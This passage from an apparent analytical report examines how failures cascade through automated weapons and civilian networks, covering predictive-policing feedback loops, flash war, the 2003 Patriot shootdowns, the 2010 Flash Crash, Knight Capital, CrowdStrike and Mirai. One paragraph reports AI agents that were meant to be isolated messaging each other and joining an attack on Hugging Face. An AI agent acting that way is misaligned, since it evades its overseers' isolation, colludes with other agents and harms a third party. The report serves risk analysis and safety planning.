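- An officer who visits a neighbourhood finds crime at its true rate.
- Crimes enter the records only if the officer finds them.

The third assumption is generous to the police, since it rules out officers who look harder in one place than in another, but the records still become misleading. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to each depends on the starting records and on chance. If each neighbourhood starts with one recorded crime, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. An officer who chose between the neighbourhoods by tossing a fair coin would eventually find that their crime rates were equal.

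If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance in B, patrols would match crime if B got 52.4 per cent of visits, but the model eventually sends every patrol there. When visits are split evenly, B produces 52.4 per cent of new records, which raises its share of visits. When B gets 60 per cent of visits, it produces 62.3 per cent of new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of visits, so on average its share of visits keeps growing.

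This result describes the very long run, and the process can be slow. Suppose the records start with ten crimes in each neighbourhood. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and is not from Ensign and colleagues, A still gets about 41 per cent of visits when the records reach 1,000 crimes, after about 25 years of daily patrols. In practice, chance in the early years would probably distort the split more than the difference in crime rates would.

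Patrols shifted much faster in a simulation by Ensign and colleagues that used drug-crime data from Oakland. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent within 1,000 simulated days. Each visit found several incidents, and every record had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, so the starting records soon stopped slowing the shift.

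Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is fairly close to the correct figure. But the calculation assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate in every district. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, the software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

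Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of discovered crimes before the software learns from them. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police drop 90 per cent of the records of crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those from B. The extra visits to A then stop adding extra records. The correction worked in the urn simulations. With PredPol, a commercial program, predictions moved around the correct ratio but remained noisy. The police need to change only the data they feed the program. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may not work if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true rates.

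Later work supports the existence of the loop, but the findings are mixed. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both in predictive software and in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Over that period, the software was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, which earlier studies had not found. Brantingham and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias in arrests during a field trial in Los Angeles, but they did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use.

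A similar loop could form if a military sent its drones to search wherever earlier drones had reported targets. The correction would help much less there, because it adjusts for how often the drones search each place but not for tractors they mistake for radar trucks. The urn model also has only one officer, so it explains how an error can persist and grow but not how it spreads. For an error to spread, many units have to use the same records, as with a shared database, where one drone's false reports could draw the whole fleet to the same valley.

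The nearest military precedent that Horowitz and colleagues discuss is VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union used in the 1980s to assess the threat from the United States. People collected its data under biased instructions, and the results reinforced the leaders' existing fears. This loop could form without the program learning anything, because its users decided what to look for.

### Takeover through a shared network or supplier

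An intruder could spread a failure on purpose. The weapons in a fleet may accept instructions or updates from the same command network, maintenance system or software supplier, so an intruder who controls one of these could reach all of them. The takeover can spread widely if many weapons depend on that source, nobody notices the intrusion before the intruder uses it, and the weapons have no other way to check an instruction.

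Militaries can limit the spread by keeping fleets on separate networks. People also provide some protection because they can refuse an absurd order. In Scharre's example, troops who received a radio message telling them to attack their own side would probably take it for an enemy trick. A weapon that received the same instruction in a valid format would carry it out unless its designers had built in a check.

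Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which the intruder is a third party that takes over one country's weapon and uses it against another to start or widen a war. During heavy fighting, the victim might have only minutes to work out who was responsible. A failure would cross borders more directly this way than through a false track, but the third party would have to avoid discovery by two governments, both with reason to retaliate.

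Deliberate attacks may also be less common than accidents. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 cases in a public database of AI failures. That database is a poor guide to war, where an enemy has much stronger reasons to attack a system.

### Flash war

A failure could also cross a border if weapons react to each other as they normally would. In a "flash war", opposing forces' automated systems would react to each other so quickly that a small incident would become serious fighting before people could stop it. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. The argument has four premises: the systems act faster than people can intervene, they have authority to fire, neither side knows how the other's software will react, and the two sides have no agreed way to halt.

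The assumption that fighting will be very fast is realistic for missile defence, where crews already have only seconds to respond. It is less realistic for a whole war, because ships and troops still take hours or days to move and weapons run out of ammunition. Automation can also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues argue that faster processing of sensor data could show a government that no surprise attack is under way. But leaders may lose that extra time if both sides use the speed to attack sooner.

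Many countries already let machines decide when to fire, but mainly in defences that shoot at incoming missiles and rockets. Two such defences facing each other would not start a war, since neither has anything to shoot at until someone attacks. For a failure to spread into war, the weapons would have to be allowed to strike back at a launcher, a ship or a base. Scharre thinks countries may hesitate to send armed autonomous drones on patrol in peacetime but could plausibly do so when tension rises, which is also the most dangerous time to have them in place. One reason would be to let a drone defend itself if the enemy jams its radio link.

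The easiest premise to accept is that rivals don't know how each other's software will behave, because militaries keep their algorithms secret to prevent enemies from predicting and exploiting them. In a hypothetical clash, country A's software answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received, and A's planners believe that country B's software answers with 0.5 times. They would expect each full exchange to multiply the force by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the clash would fade. If B's software really answers with 0.8 times, the multiplier is 1.2, and the force grows about sixfold over ten exchanges. A therefore cannot establish that its own software is safe by testing only that software. But ignorance doesn't always lead to escalation. Two cautious systems, each answering with less force than it received, would calm an incident however little each side knew about the other.

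The last premise is that no one can halt both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone. Scharre notes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Each country can still order its own weapons to stop, but may fear losing if the other continues. A hotline does not fully solve this. Moscow could have used its hotline to Washington during the 1983 false alarm, but Soviet leaders would have expected the Americans to deny an attack whether or not they had launched one. An agreement made in advance, such as a zone that neither side's autonomous weapons may enter, would not depend on trust during a crisis.

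Critics can reply that political leaders still decide whether to go to war. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although they say accidents have often raised tensions between countries. A president who learns that drones have exchanged fire for ten minutes can investigate, accept an apology or do nothing. Leaders may become more cautious if they think their automated weapons are unpredictable.

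This objection is strong against the idea that machines alone would carry two countries into a long war, but weaker against the possibility of a short clash that forces leaders to choose under pressure, perhaps after hundreds of deaths and with poor information about who fired first. Horowitz and colleagues worry particularly about nuclear powers. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces quickly might decide to strike first or let field commanders launch them. The absence of accidental wars in the past is also limited evidence, because people made most decisions to fire then.

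Nobody can derive a useful probability of catastrophe from these premises yet. Such an estimate would need at least four numbers: the chance that opposing systems clash, that the clash grows, that nobody halts it in time, and that leaders then escalate. If each could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the result would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 16.

### Whether autonomous weapons make wars easier to start

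The objection that leaders still decide also holds only if they want to avoid war as much as before. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that they may not, because a government that attacks with machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people and faces less opposition at home. A strong country could then invade a weak one more easily, while evenly matched countries might start small conflicts that grow into larger ones.

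This can happen without any malfunction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues deliberately assume that autonomous weapons do not increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war, and they expect the problem to get worse as the weapons improve. Even if autonomous weapons halved the deaths in an average war, total deaths would rise if there were more than twice as many wars. More wars would also create more chances for false tracks, intrusions and clashes between automated forces.

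The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the fear of losing soldiers restrains governments now. The financial cost of war, the damage to trade and the risk of retaliation may also restrain them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker countries to turn to terrorism or assassination if they can no longer deter an attacker by killing its soldiers. The prospect of such a response might discourage some attacks. Autonomous weapons may also spread quickly to weaker countries, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that this could narrow the military gap between nuclear powers and make them rely less on nuclear weapons.

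Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that countries keep a significant number of soldiers on the battlefield and disclose where they deploy autonomous weapons. Keeping soldiers there would expose a government's own troops to danger so that it thinks harder before attacking, but a government that already expects to be attacked has little reason to agree to this.

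## Accidents and failed tests with automated weapons

The fullest public record of an automated weapon hitting the wrong targets concerns Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. Its crews shot down two allied aircraft within eleven days at the start of the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. British and American officials investigated both shootdowns. There is much less public evidence on most other accidents, and some of it comes from a single news report.

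### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and its software classifies the objects the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, but Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

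When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step. Hawley heard stories of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and in 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning of the dangers of such automation. The Army later shortened the crews' training and used less experienced crews.

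On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The crew had followed their rules, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

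The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might use, and were so broad that a descending jet could match them. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the other signal, had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

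*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 U.S. military news story, reports that U.S. Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence. By contrast, five of the eight factors in the British summary concern the Patriot's software, rules, crew training or operation.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave officers time to recheck a target. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, switching to ready allowed the software to fire, and the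 first available launcher did. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Central Command gave a different account of the event in its summary, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The summary said that one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. The reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile.

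The two accounts disagree about whether the batteries had detected an aircraft or a false target, and about whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command is right, the case is a small real example of an error becoming more credible as it spreads through a network. The second battery had its own radar, but its report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because it used the same kind of system and its crew had probably had similar training.

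The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance across the campaign. About 60 batteries took part, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four allied countries. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

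With such traffic, even a low error rate can make alarms unreliable. If the software had wrongly flagged one sortie in 10,000, crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

The board found that the main electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, though even Hawley accepts that this could make it harder to defend against a large missile salvo.

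In a third incident, FlightGlobal (2004) reports, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot's radar after the Patriot had targeted the aircraft. The Defense Science Board says the Americans in the aircraft believed they were attacking an enemy missile system. Two weapons on the same side had briefly targeted each other, although a pilot made the decision to fire.

The shootdowns ended after the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission, but Iraq happened not to fire any more of these missiles. The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the software. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced situations they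 had not trained for.

### The Vincennes and the Soviet false warning

People can also misread correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered the launch of two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while officers reported it descending towards the ship. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's judgement.

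That finding puts most of the responsibility on people, but *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as a case in a theory of how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. The design of the shared tracking system may have added to the confusion. When the system merged reports from two ships, it gave the airliner a new track number, and some analysts think the old number went to a military aircraft far away. An officer who asked about the old number could then have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

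*Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on automated air defence, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. Different armed forces using different equipment shot down the airliners, so a common software flaw cannot explain all these cases. However, air-defence crews everywhere find it difficult to identify an aircraft in very little time.

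Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko falsely warned of an attack. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, including an American congressman, and that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. This timing made the decision harder for Petrov, the officer on duty. He had only minutes, and he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He reported a malfunction, ground radars detected nothing, and nobody was harmed. The case shows that a person can stop a false warning from spreading up the chain of command, but Petrov's estimate suggests that another officer might well have passed it on.

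### The South African gun and the F-22s

In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired on its own side during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than ten. Early press reports suspected a computer fault and said the gun had emptied its magazines. Later accounts of the military inquiry described a much shorter burst and blamed a broken metal pin in the mechanism that turned the gun. In both accounts, the burst was over before anyone could prevent the deaths. If the pin was the cause, the accident provides little evidence about autonomous targeting, although other guns of the same design could have had the same weakness.

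The F-22 failure earlier that year harmed nobody but disabled more machines at once. All eight fighters lost their computer systems at the international date line while flying from Hawaii to Japan. The pilots could still fly and followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Programmers reportedly corrected the software within about two days. The tankers were unaffected because they did not run the F-22's software, though they crossed the same ocean in the same weather. In poor visibility, or without the tankers, the Air Force might have lost several aircraft to one programming error.

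### Failed tests of autonomous boats and drones

The closest recent parallel is a U.S. Navy trial in May 2025, which The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed that November. According to the passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. It is not clear that all 30 stopped, because The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, puts the number at "over a dozen".

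The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in an internal report that the Journal saw, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned that people could die unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

Stopping is usually sensible when a boat receives instructions it cannot accept, but in a battle an enemy might try to make the whole fleet stop this way. The public accounts do not establish whether the boats received one bad instruction or shared a faulty configuration, so it is unclear how easily someone could make them stop again.

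TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that in another Navy test in 2025, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* apparently describes the same test and says the autonomy software should have stayed off until the boats were well out to sea.

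Weeks later, off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats were made by rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision. An anonymous source blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. Two other sources said the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, while the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

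Two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed during testing, according to an Air Force test summary described in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One dived 8,000 feet into the ground in Florida in November 2025, and the other spiralled down in a separate test. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company says it found and fixed a launch-tube fault and that an Altius flew successfully two days later. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested in Semafor's *Anduril CEO* that established contractors were trying to undermine the company.

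Anduril is right that developers should find faults in tests, and a crashed prototype is weak evidence against the finished weapon. But thousands of hours flown by individual drones would not reveal a flaw that appears only when many boats operate together. *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes a later trial that came closer to testing for such a flaw. The companies report that a ship using Lattice completed a demonstration of about three and a half hours, which included coordination between several vessels and responses to system failures. This is encouraging, but the demonstration was planned and the companies reported the result themselves.

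### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did other units share the fault? | Did it repeat? | Why did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Probably, in the missile criteria and crew training | A second shootdown followed by a different route | The missile destroyed the aircraft |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, at two batteries and a command centre in the official account | Similar errors in later tests | The Air Force restricted firing |
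| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Mainly one crew's misreading | Other forces later shot down airliners | The missiles destroyed the aircraft |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | One warning system served the whole country | Five false launches in one night | An officer doubted the warning |
| South African gun, 2007 | Unclear | No known repeat | The burst ended, by disputed accounts |
| F-22 computers, 2007 | Yes, all eight aircraft | No known repeat after the repair | Pilots followed tankers home |
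| Lattice boats, 2025 | Yes, reportedly more than a dozen boats | No known repeat | Crews towed the boats ashore |
| Boat collision, 2025 | Unclear | A different accident weeks earlier | The boats collided |

In the two clearest cases of many machines failing at once, the F-22s and the Lattice boats, the machines stopped working. The deadly accidents each involved one aircraft or one gun. None of these cases shows a fleet of weapons attacking wrong targets together, but few of the weapons had enough autonomy to do so. Patriot came closest, and its commanders had eleven days between the first and second shootdowns to change how they used it.

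### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The two Patriot shootdowns look very rare or alarmingly common depending on whether they are compared with sorties or engagements. Two in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, while Hawley counts two in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The first figure helps a pilot judge the risk of flying near Patriots, and the second helps an officer decide how far to trust a recommendation to fire. Neither can be used to predict the rate in the next war, because the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft could be completely different.

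Outsiders do not even have the numbers to do a calculation like this for Anduril's drones. Suppose a company runs 300 tests and the press learns of three failures. If those were the only failures, the failure rate is 1 per cent, but if the press heard about only one failure in ten, it is 10 per cent.

Secrecy affects the explanations as well as the numbers. The Defense Science Board published a short summary but kept its full report classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its F/A-18 findings. Early explanations can also change. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy first blamed the crew when the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software.

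Fatal accidents involving allies are probably over-represented in lists of accidents, because two governments want answers. The near misses Hawley heard about in 1991 produced only anecdotes. Lists of accidents also omit the occasions when automation worked, such as when a battery correctly ignores a friendly aircraft. Militaries could correct for both problems by publishing how many alarms their systems raise, how many are false, and how often a person stops a wrongful attack.

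## What failures in other automated networks show

Civilian networks provide better evidence of how failures spread than weapons do, because companies and regulators have published detailed timelines of failures that spread across a country or the world. These timelines can't show how often failures spread, because people study the cases that went badly wrong, and far more faulty updates and mistaken orders cause little harm.

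### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official timeline quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

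The weakness in this rule was that high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Every resale added to the volume, so the fund's program could sell more in the next minute.

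Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and unfilled buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to where it had started.

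The pause did not cover individual shares, and many kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Some firms had entered "stub quotes", which SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes as placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to be used, but programs looking for any available buyer or seller traded at them. The main indices still closed only about 3 per cent down, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the American futures and share regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

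People still disagree about the cause. CME objected, in a reply reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the fund's order was only 1.3 per cent of that day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could, but did not start it. SIFMA also blames spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders to mislead other traders. The crash still supports the central idea behind a flash war, because programs that each followed their instructions produced a result that almost none of their owners wanted.

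The exchanges already had a rule to halt the whole market, but the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the fall was not broad enough to trigger it. Regulators first responded with five-minute pauses in single shares. These took effect only after a trade at an extreme price, so one erroneous trade could set them off. From 2013, price bands replaced them and blocked such trades in advance. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent.

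### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new software in 2012 reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

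Knight installed the new software in stages from 27 July, but nobody checked the technician's work. The mistake did no damage until customers' orders arrived with the reused setting. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

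When trading began, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market without detecting that they had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a huge position building, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not be used to stop orders. The firm also had no procedure for disconnecting the system.

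One attempted repair then made the failure worse. Technicians suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. This left the old Power Peg code active on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

Knight's errors did serious damage but did not set off a wider crash. They involved 154 shares, and in 37 of these, where Knight accounted for over half of the trading, prices moved by more than 10 per cent, which hurt some investors and helped others. Of the civilian failures, Knight's is the closest to a weapon that keeps firing, because the machine kept working and repeated a valid action far too many times.

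The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against intruders and runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a crash can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent small files describing new attack methods to all customers quickly, without stages.

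The fault that crashed millions of computers in July 2024 was a mismatch in CrowdStrike's software. A feature released that February was defined as having 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The tests missed the mismatch because their files accepted any value for the last input, so the program never read it. Four files sent to customers in March and April worked for the same reason.

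On 19 July, a new file required a particular value for input 21. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the file because it also assumed that there would be 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

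Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix the ones that had crashed. Technicians had to repair these by hand unless they could automate the process, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike had about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors back online by 29 July, ten days after it withdrew the file. Mac and Linux computers kept working, which supports the case for varying the software in a fleet.

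CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages too. Staging would probably have caught the July fault, because any computer with the relevant version of Falcon would have crashed soon after receiving the file. Knight's staged installation did not expose the problem, because the orders that triggered the old code did not arrive until the last day.

### Hijacked cameras, robots and AI agents

Mirai was malicious software that took over cameras, routers and other internet-connected devices, which its operators used to flood websites and online services with traffic. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* traces the outbreak to a single internet address on 1 August 2016. The number of infected devices doubled every 76 minutes at first and passed 65,000 by the end of the first day. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts the peak at 600,000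 infected devices.

Mirai took almost four months to grow from 65,000 infected devices to 600,000. At its early doubling rate, it would have taken about four hours. Growth probably slowed because Mirai ran short of devices it could infect and came to depend on new variants. Nobody could switch it off centrally. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, still more than on the first day.

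Mirai's operators took control of a very large number of surveillance cameras because they wanted the internet connections, not the pictures. The attack does not show that anyone could make a police network identify the wrong people, which would also require access to the software that analyses the images.

A similar takeover may be possible with machines that move. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including four-legged and humanoid models. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that one compromised robot could infect others nearby without further human help. The researchers did not report an actual outbreak.

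AI agents can also spread a failure by communicating with each other. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). In a separate investigation, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

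### How far the comparison holds for weapons

A stock exchange can suspend trading for both buyers and sellers, but no comparable authority can halt both sides in a war. This matters less within one country's forces, where a commander can order every drone to stop, much as CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file.

The five-second pause of 2010 worked partly because low prices attract buyers, who used the pause to place orders. Nothing similar would lead opposing drones to de-escalate after five seconds, and officers would need much longer to work out what had happened. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades afterwards.

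Another difference is that munitions run out, whereas software can copy itself. Suppose an intruder took over 10,000 drones, each carrying four missiles, as quickly as Mirai took over its first devices. The intruder would control the whole fleet within a day but could fire at most 40,000 missiles before someone had to reload the drones. That would still be a catastrophe, but the number of missiles would limit the damage, whereas Knight's servers could have kept trading until someone stopped them or the money ran out. Ammunition supplies don't limit failures that disable machines, such as CrowdStrike's.

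Military networks are usually more isolated from the internet than the devices Mirai infected, which would make them much harder to take over from outside. Isolation gives less protection against a faulty update, because the military itself installs the update on the isolated systems. Isolation can also slow recovery. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file within 78 minutes because its customers' computers were connected, but a drone that receives updates only at its base would keep a faulty file until it returned.

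Secrecy also makes military systems harder to inspect. Outside researchers measured Mirai's growth from internet traffic, and Microsoft's engineers could examine the crashes CrowdStrike caused, but few outsiders can examine a weapon's failures in this way. Knight's experience suggests that an organisation left to examine itself may fix the specific problem it had and overlook similar ones.

The lesson about testing applies most directly to weapons. Knight's defect went unnoticed for seven years, and CrowdStrike's for almost five months, because nothing had triggered them. Neither defect depended on anything specific to finance or office computers. CrowdStrike's case also suggests that militaries should test a weapon's data files as carefully as its program. A new list of enemy radar signatures could make a weapon attack the wrong objects even if nobody had changed its code.

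The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders entering it. A weapon could have a similar safeguard, a separate counter that blocks further launches once the weapon has carried out the number of attacks its commander authorised. The counter would not prevent the first wrongful attack, but it would work even if nobody understood the fault. Knight's technicians also spread the fault by trying to repair the system while it was still trading, so crews need a rehearsed way to disconnect a failing system before they try to repair it.

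The 2010 crash shows that a halt should cover every system that reacts to the failing one. This is hard to arrange even under one government. In October 2010, CME Group (2010) was still urging regulators to adopt uniform limits and pauses across American markets. Two rival armed forces would have to agree on such rules without a common regulator.

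## War games and laboratory experiments

In an experiment, researchers can rerun a crisis with more time or different software, which they cannot do with a real accident. This makes it easier to identify causes. But they have to invent the crisis, and their rules may affect the result as much as the machines do.

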